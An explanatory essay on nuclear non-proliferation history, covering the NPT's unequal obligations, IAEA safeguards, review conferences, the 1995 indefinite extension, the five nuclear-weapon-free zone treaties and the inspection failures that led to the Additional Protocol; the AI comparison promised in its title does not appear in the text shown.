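# Resistance to unequal nuclear rules, from the Additional Protocol dispute to the nuclear ban treaty, and what it suggests for AI

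## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain and how its members review it, 1968–1995

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) allows five states to hold nuclear weapons and prohibits all other members from having them. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. King's College London's *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a reference work for diplomats, counts 191 parties, including North Korea, whose 2003 withdrawal remains legally contested. India, Israel and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons, never joined.

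Many members without nuclear weapons have objected from the beginning that the treaty gives different states different duties. Some have refused to accept inspections beyond those the treaty requires. Many have also written their own rules, including regional treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of whole continents and the 2017 treaty that bans the weapons outright.

In the mid-1960s many experts expected the bomb to spread to any state with the industry to build it, including West Germany, Japan, Sweden, India and Israel. Both superpowers wanted to prevent this. According to King's College London, the United States feared that a nuclear-armed ally might drag it into a war it could not control, while the Soviet Union foresaw several nuclear powers on its borders. In 1965 the UN General Assembly asked for a treaty with "an acceptable balance" of obligations between states with nuclear weapons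 and states without them. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the negotiations, in a committee of eighteen nations at Geneva. France and China, which had only recently tested their first bombs, did not take part.

### Two classes of state

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China had done so. India, which set off its first device in 1974, could join today only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its arsenal. Changing the date would require an amendment, which under Article VIII needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

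Article I prohibits the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state make or obtain them. Article II commits the other members not to receive, make or seek help in making such weapons. Washington and Moscow settled this wording between themselves in early 1967. It left NATO's arrangements alone, since no article expressly bars a nuclear-weapon state from stationing its weapons on an ally's soil. States that have no nuclear weapons but depend on an ally's for their defence, such as Germany and Japan, are called umbrella states.

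Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept international inspection of their nuclear material. It also bars every party from supplying such material, or the equipment to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is subject to inspection there. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy, as long as they comply with Articles I and II, and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how.

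Article VI covers disarmament in a single sentence. It commits every party, not only the five nuclear-weapon states, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. India and Mexico had pressed for a ranked list of steps, starting with a ban on nuclear tests. They got the test ban placed first in the preamble, but Article VI has no clear order of priority and no deadline. King's College London reads it as a commitment to negotiate, but not to agree on measures or carry them out.

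The treaty places unequal obligations on its members. Non-nuclear-weapon states give up the bomb from the day they join and accept inspections to verify that they comply. The five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals while negotiations continue, without having to account for them to inspectors, and each can veto any change to the treaty. In exchange, the other members receive a promise that the five will not spread the weapons, a claim to peaceful technology, and the assurance that their neighbours have accepted the same ban. Much of the later quarrelling arose because the treaty does not rank these commitments, so any government can treat the one it cares about most as the heart of the bargain.

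The non-aligned negotiators' demand for security assurances failed altogether. They wanted the nuclear-weapon states to promise not to attack them with nuclear weapons (negative assurances) and to help them if someone else did (positive assurances). The superpowers already gave such protection to their allies. But a promise not to attack would have conflicted with NATO's plan to use nuclear weapons first, if necessary, in a European ground war, including on the territory of Soviet allies that had none of their own. The United States was equally reluctant to make an open-ended promise of help. The non-aligned states got a Security Council resolution instead, and India cited the omission of assurances from the treaty as one reason for refusing to sign.

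### Safeguards and the exemption of the five

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in Vienna in 1957, more than ten years before the NPT. Its founders gave it the tasks of helping states develop nuclear energy and making sure that they do not turn it to military use, and these two tasks are in tension. Its checks against military use are called safeguards. Before the NPT, the agency mostly inspected particular plants and materials, often because a supplier had made inspection a condition of sale.

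The NPT required wider safeguards, and in April 1971 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model agreement for them. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA, then reports every change in quantity or location, whether it results from a transfer, plant operations or the opening of a new plant. Inspectors compare the state's accounts with what they find. Every non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT must conclude such an agreement, and by 2026 only Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia had not done so.

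The inspection system was a compromise between industrial states, which wanted inspectors to interfere as little as possible with their power stations, and other governments, which wanted early warning of any misuse. It therefore concentrated on material that states had declared and did not search for hidden material. Most of the inspection effort went to Canada, West Germany and Japan, which by the 1980s seemed unlikely to build a bomb. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 exposed this weakness, and the IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that widens inspectors' access.

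The five nuclear-weapon states are exempt from mandatory inspections because inspections under Article III verify that no nuclear material passes from peaceful use into weapons, which the treaty does not forbid these states to make. During the negotiations, American allies with large nuclear industries complained that inspections would burden them but not their competitors in the nuclear-weapon states. In response, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union later volunteered parts of their civil nuclear industries for inspection, a gesture that King's College London describes as "equality of misery". These voluntary offers cover only what each state chooses to include, and they leave out its weapons complex.

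### The Non-Aligned Movement

The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) grew out of a 1961 summit in Belgrade of states that belonged to neither Cold War bloc. It has about 120 members, most of them developing countries, and nearly all have joined the NPT. The important exceptions are India and Pakistan, which reject the treaty. At NPT meetings, the members that have joined the treaty therefore act under a separate name, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the Treaty.

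The Non-Aligned Movement was divided over the NPT from the start. When the General Assembly commended the text in June 1968, Yugoslavia and Egypt, two of the movement's founders, voted in favour, while India abstained. The roll-call published by the IAEA shows four votes against, from Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia, and 21 abstentions. The abstainers included Algeria, Brazil and Argentina, but also France, Spain and Portugal, so the list is a poor measure of non-aligned protest. Many non-aligned states joined the treaty only in the later 1970s and the 1980s, after Washington had first tried to persuade its own allies to join. The treaty had 97 parties at the end of 1975 and 141 at the end of 1990.

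The group usually works through joint working papers. In *Safeguards* (2025), for example, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties urges every state without a comprehensive safeguards agreement to conclude one, and asks the nuclear-weapon states to accept full inspections too. It also insists on "a clear distinction between legal obligations and voluntary confidence-building measures". A coordinator speaks for the group in closed negotiations and reports back to its members. Because the movement works by consensus, such a paper records what no member opposed, which may differ considerably from what any one of them wants most. Members can still depart from a joint position when a decision comes, as many did in 1995.

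### How a review conference works

Article VIII provided for a conference five years after entry into force to review how the treaty was working, and it allowed a majority of parties to call further ones at five-year intervals. Non-aligned states later made heavy use of these conferences, which exist largely because of West Germany and Italy. Both countries doubted that American protection would last and did not want to renounce the bomb permanently. They asked for a right to leave at fixed intervals, with membership lapsing unless a state chose to renew it. At the end of 1967, the United States and its allies compromised on five-yearly reviews and a conference after twenty-five years to decide how long the treaty should continue.

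The treaty has no rules for conducting a review. The committee that prepared the first review conference, in 1975, devised the basic arrangements, and the parties still adopt new rules for each conference, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2023). The conferences are the parties' own meetings, which they pay for themselves. European Leadership Network's *Organisational matters relating to the postponed Tenth (2020) NPT Review Conference* (2021) stresses that they are not UN meetings, although most now take place in UN buildings.

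A conference normally lasts four weeks. A preparatory committee, open to all parties, meets for about two weeks in each of the three years before it to settle the agenda, dates and president. Since 2000 the committee's last session has also been supposed to agree on recommendations, but none ever has (Arms Control Association, *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*). Three Main Committees divide the conference's work. The first deals with disarmament and security assurances, the second with safeguards and nuclear-weapon-free zones, and the third with peaceful uses. Regional and political groups share out the chairs. In 1995 the chairs were Nigerian, Hungarian and Dutch diplomats, and the president was from Sri Lanka. In the last stage, according to Verma (2026), in a brief for an Indian defence institute, each chair drafts a report on the discussions and the president assembles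 a final document from the drafts.

Delegations adopt that document by consensus, which in practice means that nobody objects, but this is a custom rather than a legal requirement. The draft rules for 2026, which King's College London reprints, require delegates to make every effort to reach consensus before voting on a matter of substance. If they fail, the president must wait 48 hours and try again, after which a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide, provided it includes more than half of the participating states. Non-nuclear-weapon states could easily muster such a majority but have never done so. A blog essay, *The application of consensus* (2026), offers a likely reason: a document adopted over the objections of the nuclear-weapon states would call on them to do things they had just refused to do. The custom gives every party a veto, including Iran and Egypt as well as the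 United States.

The final document adopted at the end of a review conference records political commitments but does not change the treaty. Only an amendment can do that, and after the vote it still needs ratification by a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states. A final document does not go to parliaments for approval. Delegations fight over single words in it because other governments can cite the commitments and measure conduct against them, but the commitments may have no effect because the five can later disown them without breaking the treaty.

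A failed review conference doesn't change any member's obligations, because no article makes the treaty's survival depend on a successful review. PassBlue's *Will the NPT Review End Successfully* (2026) counted six failures in the first ten conferences, and the 2026 conference made it seven in eleven. It was also the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Delegates still used the last day to set the dates for the next review cycle, which ends with a conference in New York in 2031, according to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*.

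### The 1995 package

The treaty's twenty-five-year clause came due in 1995, when 175 parties met in New York from 17 April to 12 May to review the treaty and decide how long it should last. Under Article X, a majority of all parties could extend it indefinitely or "for an additional fixed period or periods". Immediate termination was not an option, but a single short extension would eventually have ended the treaty, and a series of renewable terms would have reopened the question repeatedly.

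Canada proposed indefinite extension on behalf of 103 states, and eight more signed on later. The sponsors included the umbrella states and Russia, but also non-aligned countries such as Ethiopia, Jamaica, Peru and Senegal. Indonesia and ten others, among them Iran, Malaysia and Nigeria, proposed rolling periods of twenty-five years, and three African states joined them. Mexico submitted a text of its own. The president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, called in the coordinators of the political groups and worked out three linked decisions. The conference adopted these on 11 May without a vote, as 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Final Document* (1995) records:

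- Decision 1 strengthened the review process. It fixed a conference every five years and preparatory meetings in each of the three years before it, and it asked future conferences to look forward as well as back.
- Decision 2 set out "principles and objectives". The parties called for a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996, immediate negotiations to end the production of fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the five to reduce their arsenals. They encouraged new nuclear-weapon-free zones and agreed to consider further security assurances, which "could take the form" of a binding treaty.
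- Decision 3 extended the NPT indefinitely, on the ground that a majority of parties favoured this.

A resolution on the Middle East completed the bargain. A draft from Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the treaty's three depositaries (the governments that keep its official records), replaced one submitted by fourteen Arab states. The resolution endorses the aims of the Middle East peace process and notes "with concern" that the region has nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards. It calls on all states there that have not joined the NPT to join, "without exception", and to open their facilities to full inspection. It also calls on all states in the region to take "practical steps" towards an "effectively verifiable Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction", which would cover delivery systems too. The last paragraph calls on all NPT parties, and the nuclear-weapon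 states in particular, to make "their utmost efforts" to establish the zone early. The text sets no deadline, assigns no one to convene talks, and does not name Israel, the one state it plainly concerned. The 2010 conference declared the resolution valid until its goals are achieved, and the parties have quarrelled over it at several conferences since.

The 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) records the objections that dissenters raised as soon as the decisions had passed. Malaysia denied that there was a consensus and said that a secret ballot would have come out differently. Its delegate argued that permanence gave the nuclear-weapon states "a carte blanche", whereas a rolling term would have lasted just as long in practice and kept a legal basis for holding them to Article VI. Nigeria thought that indefinite extension removed the urge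 to negotiate quickly. Egypt objected that its own obligations would now be permanent while Israel had none. Even China, one of the five nuclear-weapon states, conceded that the treaty was "unbalanced in certain aspects".

Supporters answered that the other decisions made up for the loss. Canada called the result "permanence with accountability". South Africa, whose delegation did much to bring the two camps together, agreed that the treaty was unequal but argued that a weaker one would endanger countries like itself. It saw the principles as a standard for judging the five nuclear-weapon states. Iran went further and spoke of a "conditional indefinite extension". Decision 3 does not support this reading. Its preamble mentions the other two decisions, but its operative sentence makes the treaty permanent without any condition, so a broken promise on disarmament would not shorten the treaty's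 duration.

How much the non-nuclear-weapon states gave up by agreeing to make the treaty permanent depends on how much bargaining power they had. A threat not to renew it was credible only if enough of them were willing to let it lapse, and by early May well over half of the parties had formally backed permanence. Canada's side had the votes whatever the package contained. The package avoided a vote, so the minority did not formally reject the treaty. Still, under renewable terms the five nuclear-weapon states would have had to seek the others' consent again in 2020. After 11 May 1995, a dissatisfied state could withdraw alone, with three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind its decision, or it could stay and withhold its agreement from whatever the nuclear-weapon states asked for next.

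## Nuclear-weapon-free zones: regional treaties by states without the bomb, 1967–2026

A nuclear-weapon-free zone is a region whose states have banned nuclear weapons from their territory by treaty. There are five, in Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. The five treaties cover 115 states, of which 105 are parties, according to the 2026 edition of the *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor*, a yearly survey by Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that favours the ban treaty.

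Latin American governments opened the oldest zone treaty for signature in February 1967, more than a year before the NPT. Article VII of the NPT then confirmed that any group of states may conclude such a treaty. Zone members used this right to ban foreign nuclear weapons from being stationed on their soil, which the NPT does not forbid. They also renewed the demand for security assurances that the superpowers had refused in the NPT negotiations. Zone members could ban stationing themselves, but only the nuclear-weapon states could promise not to attack them.

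### The five treaties

The Treaty of Tlatelolco followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which had shown Latin American governments that a superpower could draw their region into a nuclear war by placing its missiles there. Parties may not test, make or acquire nuclear weapons, or receive, store, install or deploy anyone else's. All 33 states of the region now belong. Each must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and report regularly to OPANAL, a regional agency in Mexico City, that it has done nothing the treaty forbids. One article allows nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. Brazil and Argentina read it as permission to build nuclear explosives themselves, while other parties replied that nobody could tell a peaceful device from a bomb.

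South Pacific states opened the Treaty of Rarotonga for signature in the Cook Islands on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, when France was still testing weapons in French Polynesia. It entered into force in December 1986. It bans all nuclear explosive devices, which closes the loophole for peaceful explosions, and it prohibits dumping radioactive waste at sea. Each party must prevent the stationing of nuclear weapons on its territory but may decide for itself whether foreign ships and aircraft can visit or pass through. This suited both Australia, an umbrella state that receives American warships, and New Zealand, which bars nuclear-armed ones. The IAEA inspects nuclear material, and a consultative committee of the parties hears complaints and can order special inspections. The Marshall Islands, where the United States conducted 67 nuclear tests between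 1946 and 1958, became the fourteenth party in 2025.

Ten Southeast Asian states signed the Treaty of Bangkok on 15 December 1995, seven months after the NPT's members had made the NPT permanent and encouraged new zones. The Bangkok treaty took effect on 27 March 1997. *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, a paper that the signatories' regional organisation, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, wrote for a UN study, describes how the treaty works. It forbids parties to make, possess, station, transport, test or use nuclear weapons, and it bans the discharge of radioactive waste. A commission of foreign ministers, helped by a committee of senior officials, oversees compliance. According to NTI, an American nuclear-security organisation, the commission can take an unremedied breach to the IAEA or, where peace is at risk, to the UN Security Council.

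The African treaty, named after South Africa's nuclear research centre at Pelindaba, opened for signature in Cairo in April 1996 and reached the 28 ratifications it needed in July 2009. It covers the continent and its surrounding islands, and bans researching, testing or stationing nuclear explosives, dumping radioactive waste, and launching armed attacks on nuclear installations. A party that has built nuclear devices must declare them and dismantle them under inspection. The negotiators had in mind South Africa, which had built six bombs and scrapped them before joining the NPT in 1991. The African Commission on Nuclear Energy, in Pretoria, reviews compliance, and the IAEA carries out the inspections. By the end of 2025, forty-three states had ratified the treaty and ten more had only signed it.

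Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan signed the Central Asian treaty on 8 September 2006 at Semipalatinsk, near the Soviet Union's main nuclear test site. It entered into force in March 2009. Its members may not host foreign nuclear weapons, and they must accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which no earlier zone treaty required. They have no standing agency and rely on the IAEA and on annual meetings. The United States, the United Kingdom and France worried about a clause that preserves the members' rights and duties under earlier treaties. Several of the five belonged to a Russian-led defence pact, and the three governments feared that Moscow might cite it to bring its weapons back. *Central Asia Marks 20 Years of Its Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone With Renewed Call* (Asagiri, 2026) reports that the members marked the treaty's twentieth anniversary in September 2026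 with a new call for disarmament.

Mongolia borders only Russia and China, both nuclear-weapon states, so it has no neighbour with which to form a zone. Its president declared the country nuclear-weapon-free at the UN in 1992. The nuclear-weapon states disliked the idea of a one-member zone, since other single states might then claim the same legal assurances. In 1998 the General Assembly settled for the phrase "nuclear-weapon-free status", and in 2000 Mongolia's parliament passed a law banning the stationing and transport of nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states gave Mongolia a joint statement of assurances that year, and in 2012 they signed declarations promising to respect its status. These are political commitments. No regional body verifies the ban, although the IAEA inspects Mongolia under its ordinary safeguards agreement. In *Opening Remarks at Side Event*, Nakamitsu (2026),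 the UN's disarmament chief, cited Mongolia as an example of what states can do outside treaty-based zones.

### How Tlatelolco took effect without the holdouts

The negotiators at Tlatelolco disagreed about when their treaty should begin to bind anyone. Mexico wanted it to start early, among whichever states were ready. Brazil, under a military government since 1964, did not want to give up its nuclear options until everyone else who mattered had accepted the rules. Article 28 of the original text satisfied both. Its first paragraph sets four conditions for entry into force:

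- Every state in the region ratifies the treaty.
- Every outside power with territories in the region ratifies Protocol I, which applies the bans to those territories.
- Every power that has nuclear weapons ratifies Protocol II, which contains the promise not to attack.
- Every party concludes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

On these terms alone, Cuba, France or China could each have blocked the treaty indefinitely. But the second paragraph gives every signatory the right to waive the conditions, "wholly or in part", in a declaration attached to its ratification. If a state waives all four, the treaty binds it from the day it deposits the declaration. Otherwise, it can ratify and still have no duties under the treaty until every condition it has not waived is met. Under the third paragraph, once the treaty is in force for eleven states, they will meet to set up the regional agency.

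Mexico ratified with a full waiver in September 1967. By 25 April 1969 eleven states had ratified with waivers, and OPANAL began work later that year. Brazil ratified in January 1968 and Chile in 1974, both without waivers, so neither had to comply. Argentina signed but did not then ratify. Among the outside powers, the United Kingdom ratified Protocol II in 1969, the United States in 1971, France and China in 1974 and the Soviet Union in 1979. France was the last to ratify Protocol I, in 1992. Argentina ratified with a waiver in January 1994, Chile waived the conditions on the same day, and Brazil did so in May. Cuba was the last state in the region to ratify, in 2002.

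The waiver let early members protect their own territory first, and no outsider could stop them. The treaty's much larger zone, which reaches far into the Atlantic and the Pacific, applies only once all four conditions are met. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has no waiver and requires ratification by 44 named states. It has never entered into force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

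Brazil and Argentina gave up their nuclear weapons options because of their relations with each other, not because of Article 28. For some 25 years Article 28 allowed them to stay outside the zone while their military governments built uranium enrichment plants beyond the reach of full inspection. Both states also rejected the NPT as discriminatory. In the 1980s civilian presidents took office in both countries and began to visit each other's secret plants. In July 1991 the two governments agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. A further agreement in December 1991 brought in the IAEA, which inspects alongside ABACC and draws its own conclusions.

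Argentina and Brazil then accepted the regional treaty in 1994 and later joined the NPT, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. They had agreed to inspect each other as equals several years before joining the NPT, which they considered unequal. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states coordinate their controls, tightened its conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. It asked buyers for an Additional Protocol but accepted a regional arrangement like ABACC in the meantime. The exporters' guidelines therefore recognised an arrangement created by two states that had resisted the NPT. No other countries have copied ABACC, however. It grew out of a rivalry between two countries with comparable nuclear programmes, and few other pairs of neighbours have both plants to inspect and a reason to open them.

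### The protocols and what the nuclear-weapon states signed

Each zone treaty has at least one protocol, a separate agreement for outside states. A nuclear-weapon state that ratifies the most important one is legally bound to respect the zone and to give its members a negative security assurance. The general assurances that the five nuclear-weapon states have offered NPT members are political declarations. Other protocols require the outside powers that ratify them to apply the bans in their territories within the zone and, in the South Pacific and Africa, not to test there. In every zone treaty after Tlatelolco, the assurance protocol is open only to the five, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have made no such binding promise to the later zones.

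The table shows the position in mid-2026 for the protocol that contains the assurance.

| Zone treaty | Ratified by | Signed only by | Main reservations and statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco | All five | – | The United States, the United Kingdom and Russia reserve a freer hand if a member attacks with a nuclear-weapon state's support; France reserves its right of self-defence |
| Rarotonga | China, France, Russia, United Kingdom | United States | France reserves self-defence; the United Kingdom excepts attacks made with a nuclear-weapon state and members that breach their non-proliferation duties |
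| Bangkok | None | None | France, Russia and the United Kingdom submitted reservations in 2012, before a planned signing |
| Pelindaba | China, France, Russia, United Kingdom | United States | British and French exceptions as for Rarotonga; Russia does not accept that the zone covers Diego Garcia while it hosts an American base |
| Central Asia | China, France, Russia, United Kingdom | United States | France, Russia and the United Kingdom keep exceptions similar to those above |

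The United States signed the Rarotonga and Pelindaba protocols in 1996 and the Central Asian protocol in 2014. President Obama sent all three to the Senate, which has not approved any of them. On the day the United States signed the Pelindaba protocol, a White House official said it would not limit American options if an African state attacked with weapons of mass destruction. At the 2026 review conference, Nakamitsu noted that zone members still want faster ratification and more talks about the reservations.

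The exceptions weaken the assurances most when a zone member would need them. A government that is at war with a nuclear-weapon state's ally, or accused of breaking its non-proliferation obligations, cannot be sure the promise still covers it, and the nuclear-weapon state itself decides whether it does. The assurance is close to complete for a small state with no quarrels, but such a state was never a likely target.

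### The dispute over Southeast Asia's seas

The Bangkok treaty is the only zone treaty whose protocol no nuclear-weapon state has signed. Hoang (2023), in *Why China Supports the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, attributes this mainly to geography. Other zone treaties normally apply to land, territorial waters and airspace. The Bangkok treaty also covers its members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The law of the sea gives a coastal state rights over the fish, oil and gas there, but most governments hold that foreign navies may operate in these waters freely. In the South China Sea, the zone's boundary is unclear because China and several members claim the same waters.

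The protocol's wording makes this worse for the nuclear-weapon states, because it asks them not to use nuclear weapons against members or "within the zone". An American submarine in the Philippine economic zone could therefore not fire a nuclear weapon at a target in China or North Korea, and two nuclear-weapon states could not use nuclear weapons against each other there. The United States, the United Kingdom and France also wanted to be sure their ships could still call at ports in the region, since they refuse to confirm or deny whether a particular ship carries nuclear weapons.

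By 2012 the two sides had negotiated a compromise. In the economic zones and on the continental shelves, the nuclear-weapon states would observe only the ban on dumping radioactive waste. Their assurance would cover attacks on members and drop the phrase about the zone, and each member would keep the right to admit foreign ships and aircraft. The five were due to sign that July, but France, Russia and the United Kingdom submitted reservations at the last moment. France and the United Kingdom wanted exceptions for self-defence and for members that broke their non-proliferation commitments. Russia would not have considered itself bound if a member admitted ships or aircraft that carried nuclear weapons. Hoang notes that Russia's condition would have put undue pressure on members and challenged their right to decide on such visits, because some visiting navies do not disclose what they carry.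 Some members objected to the reservations, and the signing did not take place.

China has offered since 1999 to sign the protocol without reservations. It would give up very little, because its policy of never using nuclear weapons first already rules out a nuclear attack on these states. Hoang argues that it would also gain a good deal, because its missile submarines are based on Hainan Island, at the edge of the South China Sea, and would be safer if the zone discouraged American submarines from operating there. China's offer is not quite unconditional, since it also wants a side memorandum stating that neither the treaty nor the protocol affects its territory or maritime claims. With that document, it could treat its own deployments as lying inside Chinese waters and condemn other countries' deployments as breaches of the zone.

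For years ASEAN insisted that all five nuclear-weapon states sign together. In July 2023 its foreign ministers agreed to explore letting individual states sign first if they promised in writing to make no reservations (ASEAN). Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN in 2025, tried to make use of this. In early July its foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, announced that China and Russia were ready to sign and that the United States was studying the treaty (Nor Afandi, 2025, *China Willing To Sign SEANWFZ Treaty Without Reservation*). Beijing's spokesperson was more careful, offering to "stay in communication with ASEAN countries on this matter" (ThePrint, *Willing to take lead in signing Southeast Asia nuclear weapon-free zone treaty*). In September Mohamad, the source of nearly all the optimism, said that the paperwork for a Chinese signature was progressing well but that the signing would be a lengthy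 process, and that the United States had begun to show interest too (Baharin, 2025, *China's SEANWFZ Protocol Signing Preparations On Track*).

No nuclear-weapon state had signed the protocol by mid-2026. In a statement from that year's 48th ASEAN summit, summarised in GMA News' *Southeast Asia to remain a nuclear weapon-free zone*, the chair still welcomed any nuclear-weapon state willing to sign without reservations and asked experts from both sides to narrow their differences. VietnamPlus' *ASEAN conducts technical review relating to SEANWFZ protocol* describes a review that includes the option of letting the major powers attach reservations. If only China signs, Southeast Asia gains a legal version of a promise that China already makes, and the navies that worry it most face no new limits. ASEAN would also have to choose between the original protocol, which the other four nuclear-weapon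 states will not accept, and the 2012 revision, which leaves out most of the sea.

### What the zones have achieved

The ban on stationing nuclear weapons is the zones' firmest result. It binds governments that accepted it freely, it needs no outside signature, and no nuclear-weapon state openly bases nuclear weapons in any of the five regions. But most members had never hosted such weapons and had no plans to, so for them the treaties mainly formalised the status quo. Kazakhstan gave up its Soviet weapons more than ten years before the Central Asian treaty, and South Africa disarmed before the Treaty of Pelindaba. The zones matter more because they make it harder for governments to change their minds later. If an ally asked to base nuclear missiles in a member state during a crisis, the government could agree only by breaking a treaty with its neighbours or publicly withdrawing from it.

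UNIDIR's *Comprehensive study of the question of nuclear-weapon-free zones in all its aspects* (2025), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the zones with building trust between neighbours. But Argentina and Brazil, the obvious example, built that trust through their own agreements, and joining the zone afterwards confirmed it.

Zone members have limited control over ships and submarines that carry nuclear weapons. During the 1982 Falklands War, British warships carried nuclear depth charges to the South Atlantic, as the British defence ministry acknowledged in 2003. The islands lie in the area that the Treaty of Tlatelolco covers, and the United Kingdom had ratified both of the treaty's protocols. It maintained that it had broken neither, because the weapons stayed outside territorial waters. The zones also have little money and few staff. Open Nuclear Network's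 *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order*, which draws on consultations in every zone, finds that unsettled protocols, limited capacity and weak coordination are putting the zones under growing strain.

The UN last studied the zones comprehensively in the 1970s, when Tlatelolco was the only one. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked for a new study by up to 25 experts, covering existing zones and possible new ones, including the long-delayed one in the Middle East. According to UNODA, the group was cut to fifteen because the UN was short of money. China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom each have an expert in the group, but the United States does not. The group scheduled its last session for July 2026, and the General Assembly is due to receive the study at its session beginning that September.

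The zones show that states can go beyond a global treaty without permission from the powers that wrote it, provided they regulate their own territory and can begin with whichever states are ready. The regional bodies could stay small because the IAEA was already inspecting nuclear material. Regional groups have since issued declarations on autonomous weapons, but these are not binding, and no comparable agency exists to verify compliance.

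### Zone members and the ban treaty

Most of the ban treaty's members come from the zones. At the end of 2025, Norwegian People's Aid counted 60 zone members among the ban treaty's 74 parties and 20 among its 25 further signatories. Its lists give the following breakdown:

| Zone treaty | Members | Ban-treaty parties | Signed only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco | 33 | 26 | 5 | 2 |
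| Rarotonga | 14 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Bangkok | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Pelindaba | 43 | 16 | 12 | 15 |
| Central Asia | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 105 | 60 | 20 | 25 |

By the end of November 2026 the ban treaty had grown to 75 parties and 26 other signatories, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026).

Some governments see the ban treaty as the next step after a zone. When Kyrgyzstan signed it in September 2025, its foreign minister called this "a natural continuation" of the country's commitment and recalled the zone it had created with its neighbours. But the overlap in membership between the zones and the ban treaty does not prove that one leads to the other. A government with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally gives up little by joining either, so the same states would probably join both anyway.

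Of the 25 zone members that have neither signed nor joined the ban treaty, 20 voted for it in their most recent UN vote on it, including all 15 African states among them. Australia, the Marshall Islands, Singapore and Tajikistan abstained or have never voted, and only Argentina voted against. Australia has belonged to the Rarotonga zone since the 1980s while relying on American nuclear weapons for its defence. The zone treaty permits this because it regulates where weapons may be and does not require members to renounce an ally's protection.

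## What the Additional Protocol added to nuclear inspections, 1991–1997

The zone treaties rely on IAEA inspections, which had failed to detect a secret weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT member, even though Iraq ran part of it on a site that inspectors visited regularly. The agency developed the Additional Protocol in response.

### Iraq, Romania and North Korea

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in natural uranium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and chemists have to separate it from the fuel. Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre. IAEA inspectors visited these three facilities and normally saw only agreed points inside them. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists enriched uranium, separated plutonium and developed a device for starting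 the chain reaction in a bomb.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave IAEA inspectors much wider powers in Iraq than any safeguards agreement did, and they found large enrichment plants there, some of them unfinished. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written for the US Department of Energy, shows that Iraq had no duty to report some of this work. Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement by hiding nuclear material, but it did not have to report workshops that made enrichment equipment. Nor did it have to tell the IAEA about a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there.

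At least one foreign government had suspicions about the enrichment plant at Tarmiya before the war. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have done much with a tip. Its agreements allowed it to request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but governments saw such requests as confrontational, and the director general would have needed a compelling case to make one.

In April 1992 Romania's new government reported that scientists under the former regime had secretly worked on plutonium separation, and it invited a special inspection. The IAEA had not known about the work until then. Inspectors confirmed that the scientists had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in December 1985, according to the United Nations' *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1992). Hibbs's *The Unspectacular Future of the IAEA Additional Protocol* (2012) notes that the separation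 took place in a laboratory under IAEA safeguards while no inspectors were there.

Hibbs groups North Korea with these two cases, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992, after it had separated plutonium. North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams in a single operation, but inspectors soon found that this was false. Microscopic particles they wiped from surfaces in the plant pointed to several operations. American satellite images then showed two disguised structures that looked like waste stores. North Korea refused a special inspection, and in 1993 the IAEA reported it to the Security Council. Inspectors could expose the false declaration under the older agreement largely because the suspicious work had taken place at or beside declared plants.

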